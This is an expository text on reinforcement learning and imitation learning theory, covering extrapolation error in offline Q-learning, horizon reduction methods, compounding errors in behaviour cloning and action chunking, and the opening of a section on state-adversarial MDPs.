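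### Bootstrapping from actions that the data lack

An agent that learns while acting will eventually try an action it overrates and see the result, but an offline agent can't. Its targets may still use the value of an action that its data doesn't include for s′, so the network has to extrapolate that value from other states and actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called the error this causes extrapolation error in 2019, and Kumar and colleagues called it bootstrapping error the same year.

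In the cliff corridor, suppose the data only include the robot going ahead, which is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, and the network's estimate for "aside" is always higher than its estimate for "ahead" by a small fraction x. The target for "ahead" is then 1 + 0.99(1 + x)Q, where Q is the current estimate for "ahead". With x = 0.5%, the estimate settles at 198, almost twice the true value. If x is more than about 1%, the estimate grows without limit. In both cases the greedy policy steps off the edge, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error.

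Both 2019 papers restrict the policy to actions that resemble the recorded ones. In the corridor, only "ahead" remains, and its estimate converges to 100. But this also prevents the agent from choosing a better action that is missing from the data.

Pessimistic estimates, which Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993, leave every action available. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) obtains them by learning several estimates and using the lowest one for each action before taking the maximum over actions. For two equally good actions with independent errors uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the bias is +0.33 with one estimate, −0.07 with two and −0.42 with four. With ten actions, two estimates still leave a bias of +0.46, so the right number of estimates depends on the problem. If all the networks extrapolate in the same way, taking their lowest estimate adds no pessimism.

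Pessimism can also lower return when the original estimates were accurate. Suppose a familiar route is worth 6 and a shortcut that appears rarely in the data is worth 8. If the agent subtracts 3 from the shortcut's value because it has little data on it, it takes the familiar route and gets 2 less than the shortcut would have given.

### Divergence in two states

Errors can also grow without a maximum or a missing action. In the previous section's two-state example, A leads to B, B leads back to itself, and all rewards are 0. The estimates are θ for A and 2θ for B, and repeated regression makes the error grow at every iteration.

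Q-learning usually takes a small gradient step after each sample or batch instead of solving a full regression. A step of size α on the transition from A to B gives

θ ← θ + α(2γθ − θ) = θ(1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, θ grows by 8% per step and is about 2,200 times as large after 100 steps. Each step moves the estimate for A towards its target but also raises the estimate for B, which raises the target. A smaller α slows the growth but does not stop it.

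A step on the transition from B to itself shrinks the error by multiplying θ by 1 − 4α(1 − γ). For small steps, the error shrinks overall only if the data contain more than (2γ − 1)/(4(1 − γ)) transitions from B for each one from A. This threshold is 2 for γ = 0.9 and 24.5 for γ = 0.99. An agent that starts in A and stops after each step with probability 1 − γ would record 9 and 99 on average, so the error would shrink if it learned from its own runs. Off-policy learning uses data that another policy collected, which may contain too few transitions from B, so the error can grow.

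*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes the combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation as the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them stops the error from growing in the example. If the agent trains on its own data, θ shrinks. If the targets are actual returns instead of bootstrapped estimates, θ moves towards 0. If a table replaces the function approximator, the estimate for A can change without affecting B.

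The maximum-norm bounds for value iteration give no guarantee here, because each update's error grows in proportion to θ instead of staying below a fixed ε.

### Isolating the effect of the horizon

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans et al., 2025) tested whether offline algorithms could solve long tasks if they had enough data. It used four simulated robot tasks based on OGBench, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. In two of them, a robot arm solves the puzzle Lights Out with 20 or 24 buttons. In the third, an arm arranges eight cubes, and in the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. Scripted policies pursuing random goals produced up to a billion transitions per task, 1,000 times the usual number.

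None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all of them scored 0 with eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger did not solve the problem. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons on data from the same scripts, so poor data coverage is an unlikely explanation.

Long robot tasks are also harder in other ways, so Park and colleagues built a simpler test, a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in which every wrong action leads back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 at each step until it reaches the end. They compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up the rewards from 64 recorded steps before using a value estimate. In the longest lock, this reduces the number of updates needed to carry information from the end to the start from 4,096 to 64. The data covered all states and actions evenly, and both versions used double Q-learning.

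Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but one-step updates produced much less accurate values, especially in states far from the goal, and their success rate fell faster as the lock grew. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

A learned Q-function can have large value errors even when its training errors are small. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that on a deterministic chain without discounting, the error in a state's value equals the sum of the Bellman residuals (estimate minus one-step target) from that state to the end. If all 1,000 residuals on a chain are +0.1, the first state's value is 100 too high, but if their signs are random and independent, the typical error is only about 3.2.

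Xu and colleagues assume in their theory that the residuals have random signs, so the predicted error grows with the square root of the horizon. If the residuals stayed the same size, the error would grow by a factor of 2.8 between 512 and 4,096 states. In their own version of the lock, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold. Either the residuals became larger in longer locks, or most of them had the same sign.

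### Longer targets and shorter chains of updates

The 64-step version of DQN uses n-step returns. The target for the first action in a recorded sequence is

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n−1} + γ^n maxₐ Q(s_{t+n}, a).

With n-step targets, the maximum is taken only once every n steps. In the earlier example with five equally good actions and γ = 0.99, ten-step targets reduce the limit of the bias from 66 to 6.3, if the noise in the estimates stays the same.

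Longer targets have two drawbacks. First, a sum of many random rewards varies more than a single reward. The sum of ten independent rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of about 3. Second, the target includes the results of the recorded actions after the first, even if the agent would now choose better ones. A good first action can therefore receive a low value because the later recorded actions were poor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that it becomes unclear which policy's value the estimate represents.

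A hierarchical policy also shortens the chain of decisions. Its upper level chooses a subgoal some steps ahead, and its lower level chooses the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues combined such a policy with n-step values in SHARSA. The upper level samples 32 possible subgoals from a model of the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value, while the lower level imitates recorded actions. SHARSA learns the value of the recorded behaviour, so its training targets contain no maximum. It assumes that the recorded actions are close to optimal within each short segment.

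The table gives success rates after training on a billion transitions. The first two methods use the same algorithm, which chooses high-value actions close to those in the data. The first uses one-step targets and the second uses n-step targets, where n is 25 for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. Hierarchical imitation does not learn values.

| Task | One-step targets | n-step targets | Hierarchical imitation | SHARSA |
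|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 5% | 96% |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| Humanoid maze (after 1 million training steps instead of 5 million) | 5% | 82% | 19% | 48% |

The results on the puzzles and the maze support the view that accumulated value errors limited the one-step method. On the cubes, n-step targets achieved nothing, and imitation with subgoals did slightly better than SHARSA. The main obstacle there was probably learning which action to take towards a distant goal.

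Longer targets also needed a lot of data. On the 20-button puzzle, the one-step method scored 17% with a million transitions and the n-step method scored 0. With ten million, the one-step method scored 19% and the n-step method scored 40%. But more data did not always help, and SHARSA's score on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

Another way to shorten the chain is to treat several actions as one decision, called a chunk. The estimate Q(s, a₁, …, a_L) then gives the value of taking all L actions in turn. Its target uses the rewards that those same actions earned, so a bad second action does not count against a good first one. But the agent has to search among far more possibilities. For a robot with 20 motors, a chunk of eight actions consists of 160 numbers. The agent also executes the whole chunk without reacting to what happens during it. Chunks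 are also used in imitation learning, which involves no value estimates.

### When the recorded actions are poor

In Park and colleagues' lock, every 64-step sequence that began with a correct action continued with correct actions. Xu and colleagues repeated the test but replaced some of the later actions with wrong ones. 64-step learning diverged even when only 0.2% of these actions were replaced, which left 88% of the sequences intact. The wrong actions did not affect one-step learning, although its error still grew with the horizon.

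Their theory expresses this trade-off as

squared error at the start ≈ (H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · Ā²,

where L is the average squared residual and Ā is the average loss from a recorded action compared with the agent's policy. For H = 1,000 and L = 1, one-step learning has a typical error of 32. With 100-step targets, the error is about 10 if each recorded action loses 0.01 on average, and about 99 if each loses 0.1. The error from the residuals grows with √H and the error from poor actions grows with H. In this model, longer tasks therefore need better data for long targets to be worthwhile.

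On the giant humanoid maze, Abraham and colleagues found that n-step learning got worse as n increased, whereas Park and colleagues saw a large gain from 50-step targets. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. When Park and colleagues used only a million transitions, their n-step method reached 1% in the maze and their one-step method reached 3%.

Long-horizon Q-learning (LQL), a method by Abraham and colleagues, keeps one-step targets and uses longer sequences only to check the estimates. The check works because acting optimally from the start is, on average, at least as good as following recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally. Suppose a recorded sequence earns 5 and ends in a state worth 20. Without discounting, its first action must be worth at least 25. LQL applies a penalty that raises an estimate of 18 to respect this minimum but does not lower an estimate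 of 30. A second penalty lowers later estimates that are too high to be consistent with earlier ones. In a random environment, a lucky sequence can make the minimum too high, which introduces a new bias.

Xu and colleagues' method, horizon-scalable Q-learning (HQL), decides separately at each recorded action whether to extend the target. It continues only if the current estimate rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from a model of the data. They compared the methods on six groups of OGBench tasks, first after offline training and then after further training in the environment:

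| Method | Mean success, offline | Mean success, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of eight actions | 21% | 45% |
| LQL | 34% | 62% |
| HQL | 40% | 74% |
| HQL with chunks | 41% | 81% |

Chunks alone reached 100% on two groups of arm tasks but 0% on both humanoid mazes. Fixed eight-step targets reached 49% on average after further training.

Of the HQL targets that Xu and colleagues logged, 77% covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six, although the limit was 16. When they removed the test for extending targets and extended every one, this version had the worst average performance of all the methods they tried. A long chain of mostly one-step updates can therefore produce useful values if the few longer targets follow good actions. The test relies on the same estimates it is meant to improve, so it can fail when they rank actions wrongly.

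Other results from 2026 also favour flexible lengths. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) introduces an algorithm that chooses a future subgoal and the number of steps to it. The algorithm outperformed fixed-length methods across 50 OGBench tasks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the optimal policy. For example, if a door may close halfway through a chunk, the best policy responds to whether it closes, and no fixed chunk of actions can match that policy.

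A long horizon does not always require much more data. Park and colleagues cite a 2021 theoretical result by Zhang, Ji and Du for MDPs small enough to store in a table, with a total reward of at most 1 per episode. In these MDPs, the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy grows only logarithmically with the horizon H. Park and colleagues leave open whether deep reinforcement learning can achieve anything similar.

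## Learning from demonstrations: when prediction errors compound and when they do not

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. It uses no value estimates, so it avoids the bootstrapping errors of Q-learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning with the demonstrated states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. But the learned policy then has to act for whole episodes, in states that depend on its own earlier actions.

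For many years the standard result was that the loss of return can grow with the square of the horizon. Newer results range from no growth to exponential growth, depending largely on whether the learner can reproduce the expert's actions exactly.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the states the expert visits, averaged over the H steps of an episode. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound limits the learner's loss of return relative to the expert to RHε, where R is the largest possible return, or to H²ε if every step can give a reward of up to 1. The learner makes a mistake during the episode with probability at most Hε, and it can then lose the whole return because ε does not limit its errors in states the expert never visits.

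A robot in the cliff corridor can lose exactly H²ε. Suppose it steps aside in cell 1 but would go ahead in every other cell. Its error rate over the expert's 100 steps is 1%, yet it loses the full return of 100, which equals 0.01 × 100². If it instead had a 1% chance of stepping aside in each cell, it would lose 37.2 on average.

With n recorded episodes and a finite class Π of candidate policies, behaviour cloning reaches an error rate of order log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1−δ. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster et al.) points out that longer episodes do not improve this rate in general, although they contain more data, because the steps of one episode depend on each other. If a driver meets a closed road in one episode out of 100, 100 episodes contain about one such case, whether they last 50 steps or 5,000.

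Together, the two results give a loss on the order of RH·log(|Π|/δ)/n. With rewards of up to 1 per step, a horizon ten times as long requires a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same loss.

### Recoverability and DAgger

The recoverability parameter μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards:

μ = max [Q_h(s, π∗(s)) − Q_h(s, a)],

where π∗ is the expert, Q_h is the expert's action-value function at step h, and the maximum is over all states, actions and steps. It is H in the cliff corridor and 2 beside the kerb.

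A small μ helps only if the learner knows how to recover, and an expert who never slips never demonstrates that. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced, therefore collects data in the learner's own states:

1. The learner runs its current policy for an episode.
2. For every state in that episode, the expert names the action it would have taken. The learner's actions still determine what happens next.
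3. The learner adds these states and labels to its dataset and trains on all of it.
4. After n rounds, it returns a final policy.

If the robot steps off the kerb in one round, the expert labels that state with the action of stepping back up, and the next policy can learn this. By the performance difference lemma, the loss is at most μ times the expected number of mistakes in the learner's own states. DAgger trains on those states, so its loss is of the order of μH·log|Π|/n. In the kerb example with 1,000 steps, μH is 2,000, while the H² in the bound for behaviour cloning is a million. In the cliff corridor the two factors are equal, because a robot that has fallen cannot recover, whatever action the expert labels.

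DAgger needs an expert to label new states in every round, which may be expensive or impossible, so many systems still learn from recorded demonstrations alone.

### Counting episodes with a mistake

Foster and colleagues begin their revision by observing that a long episode gives more chances to detect a wrong policy. Suppose that in 5% of the expert's episodes, a candidate policy would choose at least one action differently from the expert. The chance that it matches every action in 100 recorded episodes is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, however long the episodes are.

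The same calculation works for a whole class of deterministic policies that includes the expert. Let ρ be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in an episode. A policy with a given ρ matches all n recorded episodes with probability at most e^(−ρn). With probability 1−δ, every policy that fits the data perfectly therefore has

ρ ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The learner loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement, so its loss is at most Rρ. For a million candidates, 1,000 episodes and δ = 1%, ρ is at most 1.8%, so the learner loses at most 1.8% of the largest possible return, or 1.8 if R = H = 100. The older bound for the same numbers is 184, which is more than the largest possible loss of 100.

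The older argument gives too high a bound here because its two steps reach their worst cases in different problems. The error rate per step can be as high as ln(|Π|/δ)/n only if every step of the bad episodes is a mistake, whereas the chance of any mistake in an episode can be as high as εH only if each bad episode contains exactly one.

A neural network usually gives probabilities rather than a single action, and it rarely fits its data perfectly. Foster and colleagues therefore analyse behaviour cloning with the log loss, which chooses the policy that minimises the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded steps. This is also the standard training objective of language models. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the chosen policy is the one that makes the recorded episodes, taken as wholes, most likely. If the class contains the deterministic expert, then with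 probability at least 1−δ

J(π∗) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

The proof has three parts:

1. Maximum likelihood keeps the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions of whole episodes below 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. (This distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.)
2. ρ is at most four times that distance.
3. ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both produce the same episode until they disagree. This allows the proof to move from the expert's states to the learner's without multiplying by H.

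### What still depends on the horizon

The bound contains no H, but both R and log|Π| can grow with it. Foster and colleagues give these rates for a deterministic expert, where Π_h is the set of candidate policies for step h:

| | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R·log\|Π\|/n | HR·log(max \|Π_h\|)/n |
| Reward of up to 1 per step (R = H) | H·log\|Π\|/n | H²·log(max \|Π_h\|)/n |

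If each step has its own policy, the learner has to learn H separate policies, and the rate is quadratic in H again. DAgger improves on this rate because its bound replaces one factor of H with μ. If all steps share one policy, DAgger's bound of μH·log|Π|/n is no better than behaviour cloning's linear rate unless μ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues stress the shared-policy case because nearly all practical work on imitation shares parameters across steps.

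No method can beat the linear rate in general. Suppose an episode has a 1/n chance of starting in a rare state and staying there, and two candidate experts differ only in that state. About 37% of datasets with n episodes contain no example of it. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess adds 1 to the loss at every step of such an episode, so the average loss is proportional to H/n. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this size for an MDP with two states, two actions and μ = 1, which holds even if the learner can query the expert during training. The mistakes in this example repeat without making each other worse, just as a classifier that had learned a category wrongly would repeat its mistake across H independent examples from it.

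An expert who acts at random is harder to copy. Suppose the expert chooses with equal probability between a route with return H and one with return 0. A learner that picks the worse route 51% of the time loses 0.01H, and estimating a probability to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 episodes. The loss generally falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n. With rewards of up to 1 per step, it is on the order of H√(log|Π|/n), so keeping the loss fixed as H grows takes a number of episodes proportional to H², even with a shared policy. If no single action raises or lowers the expected return by more than a constant, the main term falls to the order of √(H·log|Π|/n), and the number of episodes again grows only linearly with H.

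Asking the expert for labels can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In an example by Foster and colleagues with two-step episodes, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can make up for any deviation from it. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a few episodes.

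### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training experts, recording their episodes at different lengths, and cloning the experts from those recordings. The learner started with new random weights but had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure walks by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the learner chooses among nine actions based on the screen image. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled rewards so that the expert's average return was 1 at every horizon.

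In Walker2d, the learner lost about the same share of the expert's return at every horizon. Because of the scaling, a constant share means the loss in unscaled reward grows linearly with the horizon. In BeamRider, the learner lost a slightly smaller share at longer horizons, which Foster and colleagues attribute to long episodes containing more data.

The loss did grow with the horizon in two other tasks. In one, a small language model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. In the other, where the loss grew only slightly, a car had to avoid obstacles on its way to a goal. Foster and colleagues explain both results by the complexity of the expert. Walking for 500 steps requires the same policy as walking for 50, but closing more brackets requires a more complex one, so log|Π| has to grow. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the expert's weights, which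 is only a rough proxy for complexity, rose strongly with H for brackets and much less for the car.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

All these rates assume that the policy class contains the expert. If the best policy in the class has an error rate of ε per step in the expert's states, more demonstrations cannot bring the error below ε, and behavior cloning that minimizes the number of mistakes can again lose on the order of RHε.

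For log loss, they bound the loss by a quantity of order R(log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε′), where ε′ is the chi-squared distance between the expert's episodes and those of the best policy in the class. H no longer appears in the formula, but ε′ describes whole episodes and can grow with their length. If the best policy chooses the expert's action with probability 0.99 at every step, ε′ is 0.99^(−H) − 1, which is 0.11 for 10 steps and 1.7 for 100. At 100 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The result is useful when the mismatch over a whole episode is small, which is a much stronger condition than a small error rate per step.

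Training on the states the learner visits still helps here. If DAgger finds a policy with error rate ε on the states that policy visits, the policy's loss is at most μHε by the performance difference lemma.

Such a mismatch often arises because the expert sees more than the learner. Engineers often train an expert in a simulator, where it sees the exact state, and then train a second policy to imitate it from camera images or other partial observations. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study this procedure, called expert distillation, in *To Distill or Decide?*. They measure the learner's uncertainty about the state at each step by the decodability error e. This is 1 minus the probability of the most likely state given everything the learner has observed so far, averaged over episodes.

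Suppose the learner picks a state at random according to these probabilities and does what the expert would do there. If the most likely state has probability 1−e, the learner picks the true state with probability at least (1−e)², so it is wrong with probability at most 2e. Adding this up over the episode gives the bound of Song and colleagues, that the learner loses at most twice the sum of the decodability errors if the total reward is at most 1. With an error of 0.001 at each step, the bound is 0.2 for 100 steps, but for 1,000 steps it is 2, which is uninformative.

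The sum grows with the horizon only if the uncertainty persists. If the learner is unsure during the first ten steps and certain afterwards, making the episode longer does not increase the bound. Uncertainty is more likely to fade when the dynamics are deterministic, because each new observation helps identify the state and the dynamics add no new randomness. With random dynamics, every step can add uncertainty, and Song and colleagues show that some of the resulting error can be impossible to remove.

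In their experiments with simulated walking and running robots, adding more motor noise made distillation less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same observations. The best expert for a task was also not always the best one to imitate. Training the expert with extra motor noise could improve the learner's performance and reduce its errors in predicting the expert's actions, which fits the idea that noise makes an expert's behaviour smoother.

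### Why continuous actions are different

A robot's action is often a set of real numbers, such as joint torques, and a learner almost never reproduces a real number exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a learner that sees n exact values of an unknown function whose slope is at most 1. The learner can predict new values to within about 1/n, but the probability that a prediction is exactly right can be zero. In that case its error rate, as the earlier bounds define it, is 100%, so neither the quadratic bound nor the log-loss bound gives any guarantee.

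Quantising actions, which means rounding them to a grid, makes exact matches possible again. But the rounding adds a small error at every step, and the results of Simchowitz and colleagues imply that this error can also compound.

With real-valued actions, the size of an error matters, and so does what the environment does with it. Control theory describes this by stability. Let x_t be the state and u_t the action at step t. Take two runs of the same system with different starting states and actions. The system is exponentially stable, in the sense that Simchowitz and colleagues use, if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

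‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ_{k≤t} Cρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖.

The effect of each disturbance shrinks by a factor of ρ per step, where ρ is a decay rate, not the probability of disagreement above. If the errors in the actions are small, the two runs therefore stay close together however long the episode is.

A system can be stable in open loop, when the actions are fixed in advance, and in closed loop, when a policy chooses them in response to the state. If the learner's own closed loop is stable, its loss is at most a constant times its total prediction error on the expert's states, so errors do not compound. Stable dynamics, both in open loop and under the expert's control, do not guarantee that the learner's closed loop is stable.

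Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this expectation is wrong. They construct problems in which the dynamics are stable in both senses, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and a learner can reach a small error ε_n on the expert's states with n demonstrations. Yet any learner that returns a "simple" policy has, for at least one of the possible systems, an execution error of at least a constant times

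min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}.

A simple policy depends only on the current state, and its average action varies smoothly with that state, with slope at most L and curvature at most M. Any random noise it adds must not depend on the state. Until the cap takes effect, the prediction error grows by a factor of 132 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. The bound applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning that knows the cost function.

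### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the policy adds a number to each. With one choice of parameters, the systems and their experts are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x, without control | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.95x + 0.3y |
| Next y, without control | −0.3x + 0.6y | 0.6y |
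| Expert adds to x | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert adds to y | 0.3x | 0 |

Both systems are stable without control. In system 1, x alone would grow by 20% per step, but a positive x lowers y, and a lower y pulls x back down. With its expert in control, each system moves x to 0 in one step and shrinks y by 40% per step.

The demonstrations in this part of the state space all start with x = 0. In both systems the expert adds −0.3y to x and nothing to y, and x stays at 0. The demonstrations from the two systems are identical, and they contain no information about what to do when x is not 0.

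A learner that copies these actions adds ax − 0.3y to x, and it has to choose the number a without any evidence. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x in system 1 and (a − 0.95)x in system 2. These two factors differ by 2.15, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.075 or more. In that system, any error in x grows by at least 7.5% per step, which makes it at least about 1,400 times as large after 100 steps.

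Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not match the demonstrations. By adding −0.3y, the learner copies the part of the expert's behaviour that cancels the system's natural stability. It cannot copy the correction the expert uses to replace that stability, because no demonstration shows it.

The growth requires a small initial error in x. The full construction creates this error by starting half of the episodes in another region, where the correct action is a complicated function that the learner can only estimate. After one step from there, the expert lands exactly at 0, while the learner misses by about ε_n.

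The proof depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that are stable in the true system. For dynamics that are unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove the stronger result that the error can double at every step, up to a constant limit, whatever policy the learner uses and even if the expert stabilises the dynamics. The number of state coordinates this result requires grows only with the logarithm of H.

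Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its expert always played its average action, so the log-loss theorem does not explain why plain behaviour cloning worked equally well at all horizons. The exponential bound holds for specially built systems, and the Walker2d result shows that errors can compound much less in ordinary control tasks.

### Policies that are not simple

The exponential lower bound for stable systems requires a smooth policy without memory. To show what happens without these restrictions, Simchowitz and colleagues use an even smaller system, in which the next x is 1.1x or −1.1x plus the action, and the learner does not know the sign. Any fixed rule that adds kx lets errors grow by at least 10% per step for one of the signs. Other policies do better:

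- A policy that alternates between adding −1.1x and adding 1.1x reaches 0 within two steps for either sign.
- A policy that chooses between these two actions at random reaches 0 with probability 1/2 at each step. After ten steps it has failed to do so in one run out of 1,024, although x is then about 2,700 times its original size.
- A policy with memory can work out the sign from its first step and then correct x exactly.

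Diffusion policies, which generate actions with a diffusion model, can split their probability between very different actions, much like the random policy. Researchers usually justify them as a way to copy experts who solve a task in several ways. The example suggests that they may also help when the expert always acts the same way.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on the system from their proof. Errors compounded strongly under behaviour cloning with squared error, and its execution error rose during training while its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy did better, and one that executed four or eight actions at a time did better still. Over long episodes, purely random actions kept the error lower than any learned policy did, because the system settles by itself. However, the experiment measured deviation in only one direction, and a random policy would not have completed a real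 task.

### How action chunks restore stability

Action chunking means executing several actions at a time, and it is also used in Q-learning with chunks. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) use stability to explain its effect in imitation. While the robot executes a chunk, it does not react to the state, so one bad reaction cannot lead to another. If the dynamics are stable in open loop, earlier errors shrink until the next chunk begins.

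Suppose the next state is 0.9x plus the action, where x is the current state. If the learner adds 0.2x at every step, x grows by 10% per step. Suppose instead that the learner plans a chunk of ℓ actions in advance from a starting state x₀, using a wrong model in which the next state is 0.5x plus the action. The model predicts that x will shrink by 30% per step, so the learner plans to add 0.2x₀, then 0.14x₀, then 0.098x₀, and so on. After the chunk, the true state is (2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.7^ℓ)x₀.

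| Actions per chunk | Change in x over one chunk | Change in x over about 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | × 9,400 |
| 4 | × 1.07 | × 5.3 |
| 8 | × 0.80 | × 0.07 |

Neither the policy nor the model has improved, but a chunk of eight actions turns exponential growth into decay.

Zhang and colleagues prove this in general. If the dynamics are open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation from the expert over an episode is at most a constant, independent of H, times the squared prediction error on the demonstrations. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants, and longer chunks bring little further benefit. The theorem assumes that each chunk is consistent with some stable combination of a policy and a model, as in the example, and standard training includes no check for this.

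For chunking to help, the robot has to execute the chunk, because predicting eight actions and using only the first leaves the feedback loop unchanged. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions the policy predicted and how many the robot executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of predicted actions had a much smaller effect. The actions were target positions for the arm, and a fast low-level controller tracked them, which makes the system that the policy acts on stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made the results far worse.

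### Demonstrations that include disturbances

For systems that are unstable without control, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but record the action the expert intended. In the pair of systems above, the noise would move x away from 0, and the expert would respond with −1.2x in one system and 0.95x in the other. From these responses, the learner can tell which system it is in and how to correct the error. Because the noise enters through the actions, as the learner's own errors do, it produces the most data in the directions where those errors would grow fastest.

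If half of the episodes contain noise of size σ, the squared deviation over an episode is at most of the order of H/σ² times the squared prediction error on the mixed data. This bound requires that the expert stabilises the system, the dynamics and both policies are smooth, and σ is not too large. Under further assumptions about the errors, the factor H applies only to a term that vanishes faster than the rest of the bound as the amount of data grows.

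The other half of the episodes should be free of noise. If every episode is noisy, the data may never include the expert's exact path, and Zhang and colleagues show that this can leave an error that more data of the same kind does not remove. In HalfCheetah, recording the noisy actions as labels was catastrophic at high noise levels, whereas recording the expert's intended actions improved performance.

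On that task, one round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger, and nobody had to label the states the learner visited. Random disturbances may still be unacceptable for some robots, such as those that handle small objects very precisely.

Natural variation in the demonstrations can have the same effect. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's states are spread smoothly over all directions, plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy has an execution error at most on the order of H times its prediction error, plus a small term for states near the edge of the data. This holds even if the dynamics are unstable without the expert.

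The table summarizes these conditions. For discrete actions, it shows how the loss bound grows when the number of demonstrations is fixed or, if the class does not contain the expert, when the error rate per step is fixed. For continuous actions, it compares the error in execution with the total prediction error on the demonstrations. Unless noted otherwise, the expert is deterministic and the learner cannot ask for new labels.

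| Growth with H | Actions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Discrete | Total reward bounded; one policy for all steps; class of fixed size that contains the expert |
| None | Continuous | Dynamics stable in open loop; long enough action chunks |
| Linear | Discrete | Reward of up to 1 per step; one policy for all steps; class of fixed size that contains the expert |
| Linear | Discrete | Reward of up to 1 per step; separate policies for each step; DAgger with a fixed μ |
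| Linear | Continuous | Expert stabilises the system; smooth policy; noisy or spread-out demonstrations |
| Quadratic | Discrete | Reward of up to 1 per step; separate policies for each step, or a class that does not contain the expert |
| Exponential in the worst case | Continuous | Dynamics stable in open loop; smooth policy without memory; ordinary demonstrations |
| Exponential in the worst case | Continuous | Dynamics unstable in open loop; any policy; ordinary demonstrations |

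## Perturbed observations and perturbed transitions

Even a policy that copies its expert perfectly can fail if a sensor misreports the state or the environment changes after training. Researchers model both problems with an adversary that chooses the worst error within stated limits. A guarantee against the worst error also covers any sensor noise or drift within the same limits, so the model is useful even when there is no real attacker. The two problems need separate models because a false observation does harm only by changing the agent's action, while changed transitions can harm an agent that always acts correctly.

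### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) for each state s, which contains the states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. Each step works as follows:

1. The environment is in state s, and the adversary picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
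2. The agent draws an action a from π(· | ŝ).
3. The reward r(s, a) and the next state depend on the true state s.

The adversary knows the policy and the true state. B(s) usually contains only states close to s, such as the positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error.

For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | ŝ) { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

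The right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason the optimality operator is, with minima in place of maxima, so repeated updates converge to the worst-case value. The adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the observations it can show and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Therefore, at least one deterministic adversary is the most harmful from every state.

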